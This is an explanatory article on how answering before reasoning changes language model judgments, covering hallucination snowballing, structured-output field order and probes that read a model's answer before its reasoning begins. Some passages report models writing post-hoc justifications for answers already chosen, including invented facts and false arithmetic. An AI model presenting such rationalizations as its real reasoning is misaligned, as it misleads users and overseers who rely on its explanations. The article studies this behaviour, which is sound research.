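# How forcing an answer before the reasoning distorts model judgments

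## What it means for the form of a question to change a model's answer

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. People ask these models for facts and advice, and researchers ask them questions to measure their knowledge, their judgments about which actions are acceptable, and their ratings of other models' work. The person asking also chooses the form of the reply, which may be only a yes or no, a letter from a list, a score, or a paragraph of reasons with a verdict at the top or bottom. The elicitation format is everything in a request apart from the content of the question.

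Changing the form of a question often changes a model's judgment. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) asked four models to explain themselves before giving a verdict instead of after. More than a fifth of the verdicts changed, even though the moral conflicts were worded identically. This is partly because of how these models generate text.

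### One token at a time

Models read and write tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step the model calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software picks one, usually by a weighted random draw called sampling. That token joins the text and the model calculates again. Yu, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Out of Order*, give the standard formula for a text of $L$ tokens:

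$$p(x_1,\dots,x_L)=\prod_{i=1}^{L}p(x_i\mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})$$

The probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each calculated only from the tokens before it. Once a model starts a reply with "Yes", that "Yes" becomes part of the input for every later token. The model cannot delete it, though it can contradict it later by writing "on reflection, no".

Call the question $Q$, the reasons $R$ and the answer $A$. In an answer-first format the model draws the answer from $p(A\mid Q)$ and then writes reasons from $p(R\mid Q,A)$, with its own answer in view. In a reasoning-first format it writes the reasons first, and the overall chance of a given answer is

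$$\sum_{R}p(R\mid Q)\,p(A\mid Q,R)$$

If the model's probabilities all came from one consistent distribution over answers and reasons, an answer would have the same overall probability whether it came before or after the reasoning. The procedure doesn't guarantee this, because the two orders are different strings of text that follow different instructions, and the model computes the probabilities for each separately.

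A model that must open its reply with the product of 17 and 23 has to produce 391 before writing any working. If it may work first, it can write 17 × 20 = 340 and 17 × 3 = 51, then add them. Yu and colleagues measured the effect of answering first on problems of this general kind with Qwen2.5-7B, a small conventional model. Asking for the answer first cut its accuracy by as much as 67% relative to the usual order. They also point out that this can happen outside experiments, because software often requires replies in a fixed structure with the answer field on top, and guides to business writing recommend putting the conclusion first.

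The same experiments tested masked diffusion language models, which start with every position blank and fill in the ones they are most confident about, in any order. One of them, LLaDA, was an exception. It got about 55% of a set of school word problems right whether it gave the answer before or after the reasoning, while Qwen got about 23% when it answered first. On simpler, purpose-built puzzles with the answer always placed first, LLaDA settled the answer to a plain sum after about 10 of its 256 steps and the answer to a nested formula after about 203. Early commitment therefore seems to reduce accuracy more than the answer's position does. But not all diffusion models avoid the loss, since Dream, which its developers derived from a conventional model, lost up to 46%. LLaDA also got nearly all of the nested formulas wrong, even though it settled them late.

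A model that writes one token at a time can still plan ahead. In a 2025 study of the internal activity of its model Claude, Anthropic found that when Claude writes rhyming verse, it identifies possible rhyme words before writing the line that leads to them. A model can reread only the text produced so far, but it may already have worked out more than it has written.

### Chain of thought and reasoning models

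A chain of thought is the reasoning a model writes out before its final answer. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) put eight solved problems in front of the question, each with its steps written out. The largest models then solved more than twice as many school word problems as before.

In one of their controls, the model wrote a row of dots in place of the steps, which gave it extra tokens with no content. In another, it wrote the steps after the answer. In both cases, the model did about as well as it did with no reasoning at all. The formula predicts the second result, since an explanation written after the answer can't inform it.

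In 2022, users had to prompt a model to get a chain of thought. Developers train a reasoning model to produce a long chain of thought, often hidden from the user, before it replies. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes one way to do this. The developers gave an early version of the model a template with one pair of tags for its reasoning and another for its answer. The model then attempted each question 16 times, and the training rewarded attempts that followed the template and ended in a correct answer. Its score on a mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Because the reward did not depend on the content of the reasoning, this kind of training favors whatever text makes a correct answer more likely, whether or not it accurately describes how the model reached that answer.

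Reasoning models make it harder to say which format an experiment used. A reply that opens with "Yes" looks answer-first, but the model may have already generated thousands of reasoning tokens that the user never sees. According to OpenAI's developer guide, its models may generate from a few hundred to tens of thousands of these tokens, which still take up room in the context window, the stretch of text a model can draw on.

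Testers cannot always switch off a model's hidden reasoning. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra rejects requests to turn it off. *Reasoning*, a documentation page for the UK AI Security Institute's testing software, lists Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and Fable 5 models as always thinking, even when the tester sets reasoning to "none". Claude Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 do accept that setting. Conversely, GPT-5.6 may skip reasoning on prompts that look easy, whatever effort the tester asks for. Models seem prone to skip reasoning on short moral questions. In Huang's (2026) tests on moral dilemmas, reported in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, Claude Sonnet 5 at low reasoning effort used no reasoning tokens on 99.1% of calls. Experimenters therefore can't know whether a model answered before reasoning unless they check the token count.

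### Order, options and response code

The order of the answer and the reasoning is only one part of a question's format. For example, the question "Was it wrong to read my partner's messages?" can be put to a model in at least four ways.

| Instruction after the question | Order | Options | Response code |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Answer yes or no, then give your reasons." | answer-first | yes, no | the words "yes" and "no" |
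| "Give your reasons, then answer yes or no." | reasoning-first | yes, no | the words "yes" and "no" |
| "Answer yes, no or it depends, then give your reasons." | answer-first | yes, no, it depends | the same words plus "it depends" |
| No instruction | left to the model | none listed | none |

Moving the reasons ahead of the yes or no changes the order and nothing else. Some papers call the two orders verdict-first and explanation-first.

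Without a neutral option such as "it depends", "equal" or "don't know", a model faces a forced choice. It must pick from the list and cannot express indifference, uncertainty or refusal. Adding "it depends" makes a large difference for this particular question, because the question leaves out nearly everything a careful person would ask about, such as whether the partner had agreed to it or whether there was reason to fear for someone's safety. Under forced choice, the model has to guess at those facts or ignore them. A "yes" is therefore more informative when the model could have answered "it depends".

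The response code is the word, letter or number the model must use to report its judgment, and it can change while everything else stays the same. The tester might ask for "A" if reading the messages was wrong and "B" if it was not, or might instead ask whether it was acceptable, so that "no" now condemns it. Such changes should make no difference to the verdict, but sometimes they do. Huang points out that a yes/no question ties together the verdict, the word that expresses it, and that word's place in the printed list. If a model tends toward the word "yes", or toward whichever option comes first, a single answer cannot reveal it. *From Retrieval to Weights* (2026) summarizes earlier findings that models favor certain option labels regardless of what the options say, and that the option with the highest first-token probability often differs from the one the model goes on to choose in its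 written answer.

Free text removes both the list and the code, but it adds the step of interpreting the model's reply. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva used a second model to sort free replies into five verdicts. Two people who checked a sample agreed with each other on 66.1% of the five-way labels, and on 88.7% when the only question was whether the reply blamed the person telling the story.

Real test prompts tend to constrain several features of an answer at once. One prompt in *Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) tells the model to choose exactly one option, reply with only the letter A, B or C, and not explain its reasoning. If an open-ended version of the same test gives a different result, the change could come from the missing reasons, the closed list or the letters. *Elicitation format changes zero-shot classification accuracy in a medical vision-language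 model* (2026) describes the same problem in a test on images of bowel tissue. In one format, the model had to list the three most likely classes in order. In the other, it had to give probabilities for all nine classes and was forbidden to name a choice. Because the formats differ in both the number of classes and the ban on naming a choice, comparing them cannot show which difference mattered, so the researchers had to run a separate control.

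### When a changed answer is a distorted one

When a question has a correct answer, a format distorts a model's judgment if the model gets more of the same questions wrong in that format than in another. This definition depends only on error rates, so answer-first prompts don't count as distorting unless they increase errors.

Asking a model to reason before it answers can also distort its judgment. *HALDETECT at ImageEval 2026 Shared Tasks* (2026) reports a task in which a model had to pick the one true statement from a set. Asking for the answer before the justification changed 39 of a mid-sized model's 500 predictions. Of those changes, 29 corrected an error, eight introduced one, and two replaced one wrong statement with another. The proposed explanation is that reasoning about a false statement can make the model more likely to choose it. With a different model, 3.2% of the reasoning-first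 replies reached the length limit before giving an answer.

Questions like the one about the partner's messages offer no such test. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva write that correctness in normative judgment is undefined, so a shift in the answers cannot be treated as random variation around a true value. Suppose a model condemns the snooping when it answers first and excuses it when it reasons first. One reader might call the quick answer careless, while another might say that a paragraph of reasons gave the model room to find excuses for the user. The change in answer supports both readings equally. It shows that the format partly determines the answer, but calling one format better requires a further argument.

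There are several arguments for preferring one question format to another, and none settles every case. The one that assumes the least is coherence. If a model says yes when asked whether it approves of an act, and yes again when asked whether it opposes it, it has given no usable verdict, and we can see that without knowing any moral truths. But checking for coherence only catches contradictions, and a format can slant every answer the same way without producing any. Another argument appeals to an outside standard. *DelegationBench* (2026), a test of when AI agents should ask permission before acting, compares models' choices with the votes of human annotators. Varying the order of the options brought every model closer to those votes, so it is the better format for anyone who accepts the annotators as the standard. A third argument appeals to how the model will be used. If an advice app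 lets its model reply in free text, free-text results are a better guide to what its users will get than results from a yes/no test.

A change in format has a real effect only if it changes answers more often than rerunning the same prompt does. The flip rate is the share of items on which the answer changes when only the format changes. The noise floor is the share on which it changes when the identical prompt is run again. The noise floor is rarely zero, because sampling is random. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, from Thinking Machines, explains why commercial models do not always give the same output even when temperature, the setting that controls this randomness, is zero. The floor also differs between models. Across three identical runs, van Nuenen and Sachdeva found some disagreement on 3.9% of dilemmas for GPT-4.1 and on 13.4% for DeepSeek V3, so a flip rate of 10% would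 be worth explaining in GPT-4.1 but unremarkable in DeepSeek.

### A fact about the model, or about the asking

A model's measured answer can reflect the way the question was asked as well as the model itself. Survey researchers have studied much the same problem in people for decades. For models, the effect of the question's form clearly varies from case to case. *DelegationBench* put the same 48 questions to ten models in five equivalent formats and recorded how often each model chose to act. The largest shift between formats was 4.2 percentage points for Claude Opus 4.8 and 52.5 for GPT-OSS-20B. One format is therefore enough to learn something about Opus on these questions, while a single score for GPT-OSS may reflect the prompt as much as the model.

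Changing the form of a question can also shift how often models give an answer without removing the difference between two kinds of cases. *MuSeToM* (2026) asked models whether an event had changed a character's belief, and varied the wording and the number of options. Both affected how often the models reported a change, but the models still made more false reports of change on the hard cases than on the easy ones. The gap was 19.2 points under neutral wording with three options, and it appeared in all four models.

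There may also be no single true reading to find. *Prompts and probabilities in the linguistic assessment of language models* (2026) argues that different methods of testing a model's grasp of language may tap different and equally real abilities, somewhat as speaking and understanding are different abilities in a person. That is plausible where someone can say which ability each format tests, but it is much less helpful when a format only adds a preference for the option printed first.

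## Answering first and explaining afterwards

An answer-first model draws its answer $A$ from the question $Q$ alone, while a reasoning-first model's chance of giving that answer is an average over all the reasons $R$ it might have written. An invented example shows how far apart the two procedures can land. A user asks whether a trip to Lisbon counts as a business expense. Made to answer at once, the model says "yes" with probability 0.70. When it reasons first, it notices in 60% of runs that the trip was mostly a holiday. After noticing this it says "yes" with probability 0.2, and otherwise with probability 0.8. Its overall chance of saying "yes" is

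$$0.6\times 0.2+0.4\times 0.8=0.44$$

The more likely answer has gone from yes to no, although the model and the question are the same.

The 0.70 and the 0.44 don't have to match. For the direct answer to match, the network would have to compute the average result of its own reasoning while producing a single token. Training a model to predict the next token doesn't require this.

The explanations can differ too. About 27% of the reasoning-first runs that end in "yes" (0.12 out of 0.44) mention the holiday problem. An answer-first model that has written "yes" may mention it far less often, because it is generating text to fit that answer. The user then reads a one-sided case for the deduction.

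Counting changed answers would barely reveal the 26-point shift in the probability of "yes". Over many questions like this one, two answer-first runs would disagree 42% of the time, two reasoning-first runs 49%, and one run of each 52%. The shift adds only a few points to the disagreement that already occurs between runs of the same kind, so experimenters need repeated runs to see it on questions where the model wavers.

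### Hallucination snowballing

A hallucination is a false statement that a model presents as fact. Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023), in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, argued that one hallucination can lead to others, because the model goes on to justify what it has already written. They tested ChatGPT and GPT-4, leading models of the time, on three sets of 500 yes/no questions:

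- whether a number between 1,000 and 20,000 was prime (every number was)
- whether any US senator had represented a given state and attended a given college (none had)
- whether a list of 12 one-way flights contained a route from one city to another (it never did).

The questions did not ask for the answer first, but the models gave it first anyway. The opening token was "yes" or "no" in 95.67% of GPT-4's replies and 98.40% of ChatGPT's. GPT-4 got 16.6% of the questions right and ChatGPT 39.87%, both worse than a coin toss. Every wrong answer came with a justification. GPT-4 denied that 9677 is prime, for instance, on the ground that it equals 13 × 745. (That product is 9685.)

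Zhang and colleagues then opened a new session and asked the same model about the supporting claim alone. GPT-4 answered no when asked whether 13 divides 9677. Overall, GPT-4 rejected 87.03% of its own false claims and ChatGPT rejected 67.37%. Zhang and colleagues call such a claim a snowballed hallucination. These hallucinations are evidence against the common view that models hallucinate only when they lack the relevant information.

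Every question in a set had the same correct answer, which ensured that any wrong reply would contain a specific claim to check, such as a factor or a senator's name. The weakness of this design is that the accuracy figures partly measure a model's preference for one word. GPT-4 tended to deny that numbers were prime, which would have scored well on a list of composite numbers. The follow-up check on the primes has the same problem, because a model that always said "no" would have passed. The other two sets are more convincing, because the models said "yes" to the question and "no" to the claim that supported it, and a fixed preference for one word can't explain both. On the flights, GPT-4 rejected its own false claims in 94.3% of cases.

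Random sampling doesn't explain the errors either. GPT-4's error rate was 83.4% with the randomness setting at zero and 81.7% at 0.9.

When the researchers asked for the steps first by adding "Let's think step by step", GPT-4's error rate fell to 3.87% and ChatGPT's fell from 60.13% to 9.40%. Neither model made any mistakes on the senator questions. Snowballing still occurred in the remaining errors. GPT-4 gave 58 wrong answers, and 55 of them contained a claim that it rejected when asked about it separately. A false step early in the reasoning can lead to the same problem as a false answer at the start. In one attempt at a flight problem, for example, ChatGPT listed three flights out of a city that had two, then built its route on the flight that didn't exist.

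### Problems that take more than one step

Zhang and colleagues also gave a theoretical reason to expect errors from immediate answers. Nearly all large language models are transformers, which pass the text through a fixed number of layers to produce each token. A layer does many calculations in parallel, but a calculation that depends on the result of another has to happen in a later layer, and the number of layers doesn't grow with the length of the problem. Tracing a route through a list of flights requires a series of these dependent calculations, because the flights worth considering at the third stop depend on where the first two led.

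In 2023, William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved that transformers that store numbers with limited precision and generate only one token can solve only problems in a class called $\mathsf{TC}^0$. Roughly, a problem belongs to $\mathsf{TC}^0$ if it can be solved by a circuit with a fixed number of layers, made of simple gates that test whether enough of their inputs are on, where the number of gates grows at most polynomially with the input's length. Finding a path through a network is at least as hard as any problem in the class $\mathsf{L}$, which covers everything a computer can solve with memory that grows only as the logarithm of the input's length. If a transformer could answer every path-finding question in one token, $\mathsf{TC}^0$ would contain all of $\mathsf{L}$, and the argument assumes that it doesn't. The argument is looser for primality testing, where it shows only that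 a one-token method would put the problem in $\mathsf{L}$, which Zhang and colleagues treat as unlikely.

The theorem describes what happens as problems grow, so it doesn't prove that GPT-4 had to fail on these questions. Only about 2,100 primes lie between 1,000 and 20,000, few enough for a large network to memorize. The theorem also doesn't obviously apply to the senator questions, which require searching remembered biographies rather than following a long chain of reasoning. Yet asking for steps removed every error there too. The one-step limit means that immediate answers must fail on some problems, but some of the failures in the experiment probably have a more ordinary cause, such as a habit of answering before recalling the relevant facts.

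Written reasoning gets around the limit because each new token sends the text through all the layers again. A model that writes 50 tokens of reasoning gets 50 more passes in which it can use its earlier results. A reasoning model's hidden tokens also provide these extra passes, even if its visible reply opens with "yes".

### Snowballing in later models

The 2023 percentages come from models that are no longer leading, and work on newer ones has mostly measured related effects instead of repeating the yes/no test. Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, examined long factual answers by Qwen3 models of several sizes. In the smallest model, an unsupported claim was 1.08 times as likely after another unsupported claim as after a supported one, compared with 1.71 times in a model about 13 times larger.

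Chakrabarti concludes that mistakes snowball faster in bigger models, based on the ratio between the chance of an unsupported claim after an earlier mistake and the chance after a supported claim. That ratio rises partly because bigger models make fewer fresh mistakes. As size increased, the chance of an unsupported claim after a supported one fell from 0.74 to 0.29. Multiplying by the ratio shows that the chance after an earlier mistake also fell, from about 0.80 to about 0.50. The larger model was more reliable in both situations, but an earlier mistake raised its error rate more.

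This correlation could also arise because hard topics produce runs of errors. To test this, Chakrabarti adjusted each model's token probabilities between one false claim and the next, to narrow the spread of their disagreement with a stronger model's probabilities. This prevented between 21% and 60% of the second false claims, depending on the model, which is good evidence that the text following the first error helps cause the next.

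*Hallucination as Commitment Failure* (2026), a study of 18 models, supports the other half of the 2023 account, that models make errors on matters they have information about. In 16% to 47% of the models' hallucinations, the model still gave the correct answer a probability of at least 0.2 when it committed to an answer, and this share rose with model size.

*HalluHard* (2026) measured how often commercial models repeated an incorrect reference from their first reply later in the conversation. Claude Opus 4.5 repeated 3.91% of these references, GPT-5 5.35% and GPT-5.2 20.48%. In versions that reasoned first, the rate was lower for GPT-5.2 (12.50%) but higher for GPT-5 (9.42%). These models therefore build on their own errors in a minority of cases, but the count doesn't show whether they would have recognized the references as wrong if asked.

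### Reasoning moved behind the answer

Zhang and colleagues compared a plain question with a request to think step by step, which changes both the order and the amount of reasoning. Wei and colleagues ran a control that changes only the order, by putting the steps after the answer. They wanted to rule out the possibility that worked examples help merely by making the model recall relevant knowledge, in which case the position of the reasoning shouldn't matter. The results for LaMDA, a Google model, are percentages of correct answers.

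| Task | No reasoning | Reasoning after the answer | Reasoning before the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| School word problems | 6.5 | 6.1 | 14.3 |
| Tracking whether a coin is still heads up | 49.0 | 50.2 | 99.6 |
| Joining the last letters of two names | 5.8 | 0.0 | 77.5 |
| Judging whether a sports statement is plausible | 59.5 | 63.0 | 85.8 |

The coin task is the clearest case. Each question lists people who flip the coin or leave it alone, so a model can find the answer by updating heads or tails once per person. LaMDA's accuracy was almost perfect when the reasoning came first, but fell to chance level when the same reasoning came after the answer.

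Reasoning first didn't always help, even in 2022. On problems that needed a single operation, the largest model, PaLM, scored 94.1% with or without it. On a multiple-choice algebra test, LaMDA's score fell from 25.5% to 20.6% when it reasoned first.

Xie (2024), in *Order Matters in Hallucination*, tested whether models give the same answer when prompted to answer first as when prompted to reason first. The study started from a well-known error in which models answered that 9.11 is larger than 9.9 and then generated a justification. Xie gave four models multiple-choice questions from four datasets, asking each question in both orders. The two orders produced the same answer on 66% to 90% of the questions, depending on the model and dataset.

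Accuracy changed much less, and not always in the same direction. Reasoning first raised Llama 3.1's score by 5.7 points on MMLU, a broad exam of school and professional subjects, but lowered it by 3.4 points on TruthfulQA, a test built around popular misconceptions. On a set of logic questions, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 72.5% answer-first and 72.4% reasoning-first, yet 13% of its answers differed between the two. Changes from right to wrong nearly balanced changes from wrong to right, so comparing only average scores would miss the effect of order on individual answers.

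Xie gives no noise floor, so how much of that 13% comes from the order is uncertain. Another reason for caution about the small accuracy gaps is that the paper's appendix swaps the names of the two prompts, although it labels the sample replies correctly.

Xie suggests that answering first suits common-knowledge questions and reasoning first suits multi-step problems. One sample question asks when to watch out for vampires. When Claude answered first, it chose the option that vampires aren't real. When it reasoned first, it acknowledged that they are fictional, but then considered the folklore in detail and concluded that one should watch out at night.

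### Field order in structured output

Programs that need replies in a fixed structure often use JSON, a text format that stores data in named fields, such as one for the reason and one for the answer. The program can read the fields in any order, so a developer can put the answer field first without noticing that this makes the model answer before it explains.

Tam, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Let Me Speak Freely?*, found GPT-3.5 Turbo answering before it reasoned when it had to reply in JSON. In one task, the model had to join the last letters of a series of words. It scored 56.7% in free text and averaged 25.2% when the prompt merely asked for JSON, though that score varied greatly with the prompt's wording. In "JSON mode", a setting that allows only valid JSON, it scored 1.78%. All the JSON-mode replies put the answer field before the reason field, although the task called for reasoning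 first.

JSON mode constrains more than the order of the fields, so other causes may have contributed to the collapse. Malformed output is probably not one of them, because another model, LLaMA 3, also dropped by about 40 points on this task even though under 0.2% of its JSON replies were malformed.

JSON mode did not do the same harm on tasks where the model picks a label from a list. Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 84.9% on a medical diagnosis task in JSON mode and 41.6% in free text. Tam and colleagues think restricting the possible answers prevented mistakes in selecting one. A developer who needs both reasoning and structure can let the model answer in ordinary prose and then ask it to convert the reply, which barely lowered the scores of most of the tested models. The developer can also put the reason field before the answer field, so that the model writes its reasoning first, provided the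 software enforces that order.

Ordinary instructions can have a similar effect. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) reports that a structured reasoning prompt stopped helping when it was part of a longer prompt that required the model to state its conclusion first.

### Rationalization, error and late explanation

A post-hoc rationalization is an explanation that a model produces to support an answer it has already chosen, but presents as the way it reached that answer. An explanation that comes after the answer isn't always a rationalization. If a model says that 91 isn't prime and then explains that 7 × 13 = 91, anyone can check the product, and it justifies the answer however the model reached it. The explanation may also accurately describe how the model reached the answer, because the network may have used that factorization before it produced its first word.

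When a model makes an ordinary error, such as multiplying wrongly in the second line of its working and so getting a wrong total in the fifth, the working still shows where the total came from. In a rationalization, the model settles on the total first and then writes the faulty line because it leads to that total.

An error and a rationalization can look identical in writing, and "9677 is 13 × 745, so it is not prime" could be either. GPT-4 rejected the factor when asked separately, which is strong but not conclusive evidence of rationalization. The network might have wrongly computed that 13 was a factor while processing the question, in which case its explanation accurately described a bad calculation.

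One of Xie's examples is harder to explain that way. Asked whether Nigeria has won a Nobel Prize, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered "no", then mentioned that the Nigerian writer Wole Soyinka won the literature prize in 1986. It explained that he had received the prize as an individual and not for his country. When it reasoned first, it mentioned Soyinka's prize and concluded "yes". The model distinguished between the writer and his country only when it had a "no" to justify, although the distinction is reasonable and nothing in the first reply is plainly false. This is a single pair of replies, so the difference could be due to chance. Repeated runs in both orders would show whether the pattern holds.

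Putting the reasoning first does not rule out rationalization. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) defines post-hoc reasoning as reasoning generated after the conclusion has been established, and notes that a model can write its reasons before its answer without the answer depending on them. Detecting this pre-commitment requires other methods. In a related result, *Robust Answers, Fragile Logic* (2025) found that small changes to a model's input could make its reasoning unsound while its answer stayed correct.

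### Reasons written for a supplied answer

Researchers can remove doubt about whether the answer or the reasoning came first by giving the model an answer and asking for reasoning that leads to it. Developers routinely do this when they have questions with good answers but no record of the steps, and then train another model on the result. The second model will have to work without seeing the answer, so it needs to produce text from $p(R\mid Q)$, but it learns from text drawn from $p(R\mid Q,A)$.

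In *Measuring and Mitigating Post-Hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured how strongly the visible answer shapes the reasoning, an effect they call anchoring. Their simplest measure, lexical anchoring, is the share of the answer's distinctive words that appear in the reasoning. It excludes words already in the question and gives rare words more weight.

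Trajectory anchoring looks at the process of writing. At each token the researchers compute the model's uncertainty about what comes next, once with the answer hidden and once with it visible. Writing $H$ for entropy, the standard measure of uncertainty, and $R_{<t}$ for the reasoning so far, the score is the average difference:

$$\frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{t=1}^{|R|}\Big[H\big(p(\cdot\mid Q,R_{<t})\big)-H\big(p(\cdot\mid Q,A,R_{<t})\big)\Big]$$

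A high score means that having the answer makes the next word much easier to predict throughout the reasoning, even if the reasoning never mentions the answer.

Probabilistic anchoring measures how much the finished reasoning gives away. If $\ell$ is the average log-probability the model assigns to the words of the answer, the score is

$$\frac{\ell(A\mid Q,R)-\ell(A\mid Q)}{-\ell(A\mid Q)}$$

with any value outside the range 0 to 1 moved to the nearer end. As an invented example, suppose $\ell$ is −4 given the question alone and −1 given the question and the reasoning. The reasoning has removed three quarters of the model's surprise at the answer, and the score is 0.75. Good reasoning should make its conclusion less surprising, so a moderate score is no sign of trouble.

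The obvious remedy is to tell the model to reason as if it didn't have the answer. Peng and colleagues tried telling the model not to reveal the answer until the end, and also tried a harsher version with threats. They rescaled the scores against reference texts, with reasoning written without the answer near the bottom of the scale and a verbatim copy of the answer near the top.

| Instruction | Lexical | Trajectory | Probabilistic |
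|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 41.9 | 47.5 | 52.3 |
| Don't reveal the answer | 40.2 | 52.5 | 50.6 |
| Don't reveal it, with threats | 40.5 | 52.7 | 49.4 |
| Plan the steps first | 30.3 | 33.3 | 40.8 |

The instruction to hide the answer slightly reduced its traces in the text, but the writing came to depend more on the answer. Anyone judging the reasoning by its wording would have thought the instruction was working.

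Peng and colleagues explain the result by analogy with ironic process theory, a psychological account of why people told not to think of a white bear keep thinking of one. They suggest that the model has to keep track of the answer in order to avoid it. The scores are consistent with this explanation but don't show that the network does this. There may be a simpler explanation: avoiding a known answer limits the choice of words, which makes the text more predictable to anyone who can see that answer.

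Telling the model what to do, rather than what to avoid, did reduce anchoring. The model first outlined abstract steps, such as "calculate the ratio" rather than "calculate 0.5", and then wrote reasoning that followed the outline. All three scores fell, even though the model could still see the answer throughout.

Training Qwen3-8B on the different kinds of reasoning also lowered its score on a mathematics competition. It scored 70.0% before training and 33.3% after training on reasoning from the neutral instruction. The score was only slightly higher with the "don't reveal" instruction, at 35.0%, and reached 40.0% with the outline method. The training material contained little mathematics of that kind, so much of the drop may be unrelated to rationalization. The differences between the methods are better evidence of its effect, because all the methods started from the same questions and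 answers.

A correct answer doesn't guarantee a correct explanation. *Can LLMs Reconstruct Why an Answer Is Correct?* gave models the right answers to questions that require combining several facts, and compared their explanations with reference reasoning. The explanations often didn't match, even on questions the models could answer by themselves. They left out key facts, used faulty reasoning or added irrelevant steps. Giving the models the evidence helped considerably on one set of questions but much less on another.

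### When the order makes little difference

Answering first might be expected to harm fact-checking, because the verdict should rest on the evidence. In *Reasoning or Rationalization?*, Devasier (2026) gave three models 500 real-world claims with relevant evidence and asked for a true-or-false verdict and a short justification, in either order. LLaMA 3.1 scored 69.7% answering first and 72.5% reasoning first, and LLaDA, a diffusion model that can fill in text in any order, scored 86.2% and 89.0%. Qwen3-8B did slightly better answering first, with 89.5% against 88.0%.

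All three shifts are under three points. Each comes from a single run on 500 claims, so Qwen's shift amounts to seven or eight claims. Qwen also had its thinking mode on and could reason at length before the visible reply in both conditions, so its result provides little evidence about answering without prior reasoning.

The task also left little for written reasoning to add. The evidence was already in the prompt, the verdict had two possible values, and the justification had room for only about 48 tokens. In Yu and colleagues' purpose-built puzzles, by contrast, a model had to find several numbers in a long passage and combine them with a formula. Qwen2.5-7B scored 91.8% on these when it reasoned first and 29.4% when it answered first. Order matters a great deal when the answer depends on intermediate results that the model hasn't yet computed, but little when the model can find the answer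 more or less directly in the prompt.

LLaDA fixed its verdict within the first few steps of filling in the text, whatever order the prompt specified. When Devasier delayed the verdict until a quarter of the justification was in place, accuracy was 86.6%. It fell to 79.2% at half and 71.9% at 90%. The model had often reached the correct verdict early and then changed it as the justification grew.

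A second experiment suggests why. Devasier fixed a wrong verdict and had LLaDA write the justification around it. In 44% of cases, the justification contradicted the verdict and supported the right answer. In the other 56%, it defended the wrong verdict, usually with faulty logic and sometimes with invented facts. For example, one claim gave the correct date of Amy Coney Barrett's confirmation to the US Supreme Court, October 26, 2020. The evidence contained no dates, but LLaDA wrote that the date was wrong and gave a false one in September.

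When Devasier then gave LLaDA these corrupted justifications and asked for a fresh verdict, it was right only 57.3% of the time, compared with 97.1% when the justifications came from human annotators. So the justifications do affect the verdict when the model has to read them first, and bad ones make it less accurate. *HALDETECT at ImageEval 2026 Shared Tasks* reports a similar effect for statements about images. The order mattered more than model size there, as a 3-billion-parameter model that answered first made fewer errors than a 7-billion-parameter model that reasoned first.

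Delaying the answer has the opposite effect in arithmetic. In *Answer First, Reason Later*, Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026) gave diffusion models 640 multiple-choice word problems and blocked them from filling in the answer until about halfway through generation. To check that any benefit came from delaying the answer, they compared this with an equal delay to a single word of the reasoning. Delaying the answer was better by 2.5 points for LLaDA and by 13.9 points for Dream, the diffusion model derived from a conventional one.

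Yeom and colleagues also found that asking a diffusion model for reasoning can backfire. When they added "Let's think step by step" to 1,069 school word problems, the share of replies in which the answer became final before most of the reasoning rose from 15.9% to 24.5%. Those replies still show the reasoning above the answer, even though the model fixed most of the reasoning afterwards.

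## Answers already settled before the written reasoning begins

Asking for the reasoning first can remedy any tendency a model has to defend an answer it has already given, but only if the answer is still open when the model starts writing and the written reasoning then determines it. A reasoning-first prompt guarantees neither condition, because it controls only the order of the text.

A model passes the whole question through all its layers before it writes a word, and for an easy question that may be enough to produce the answer. Pre-commitment means that the final answer is fixed internally before the written reasoning begins.

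### Predicting the answer before the reasoning

In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) looked for pre-commitment in five small conventional models, two from Google's Gemma 2 family and three from Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 family. The models answered four kinds of yes/no question, including whether a sentence contained an anachronism, such as a man speaking into his iPhone during the bombardment of Iwo Jima. Each prompt ended with "Let's think step by step:", and the model then wrote its reasoning before giving its answer.

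At every layer, a model represents each token as a long list of numbers, called its activations. Cox and colleagues recorded the activations at the final colon of the prompt, the last token before the reasoning. For 500 questions per task, they averaged the activations from runs that went on to end in "yes", did the same for "no", and subtracted:

$$w=\mu_{\text{yes}}-\mu_{\text{no}}$$

The linear probe is a direction $w$ in the space of activations that separates a coming "yes" from a coming "no". It was tested on 500 new questions by measuring how closely the activations for each one pointed along $w$. The options appeared as A and B in random order, so a preference for one letter couldn't explain a good score.

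The score is the AUC (area under the curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen run ending in "yes" lies further along $w$ than a randomly chosen run ending in "no". A probe that does no better than chance scores 0.5, and a perfect one scores 1. The table gives the range across the five models and the average change in accuracy when the models reasoned before answering.

| Question | Probe AUC | Change in accuracy from reasoning |
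|---|---|---|
| Does the sentence contain an anachronism? | 0.99 to 1.00 | +1.2 points |
| Is the action socially acceptable? | 0.99 to 1.00 | −0.2 points |
| Is the sports statement plausible? | 0.81 to 0.96 | +9.4 points |
| Does the conclusion follow from the premises? | 0.69 to 0.88 | +9.7 points |

The model's errors suggest that the probe detects the answer the model has committed to, rather than the correct answer, which the model usually reaches anyway. Qwen 2.5 7B got 87% of the anachronism questions right after reasoning, so a probe that tracked the truth perfectly would have mispredicted about 13% of its final answers. The probe for this model scored 1.000 to three decimals, so it was predicting the wrong answers as well as the right ones.

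As Cox and colleagues expected, the probe did worst on logical deduction, where reasoning helped accuracy most. A typical question gives the relative positions of three books on a shelf and asks whether the black one is leftmost. If the model has to work through the premises to find the order, there is no answer for the probe to read before the reasoning starts.

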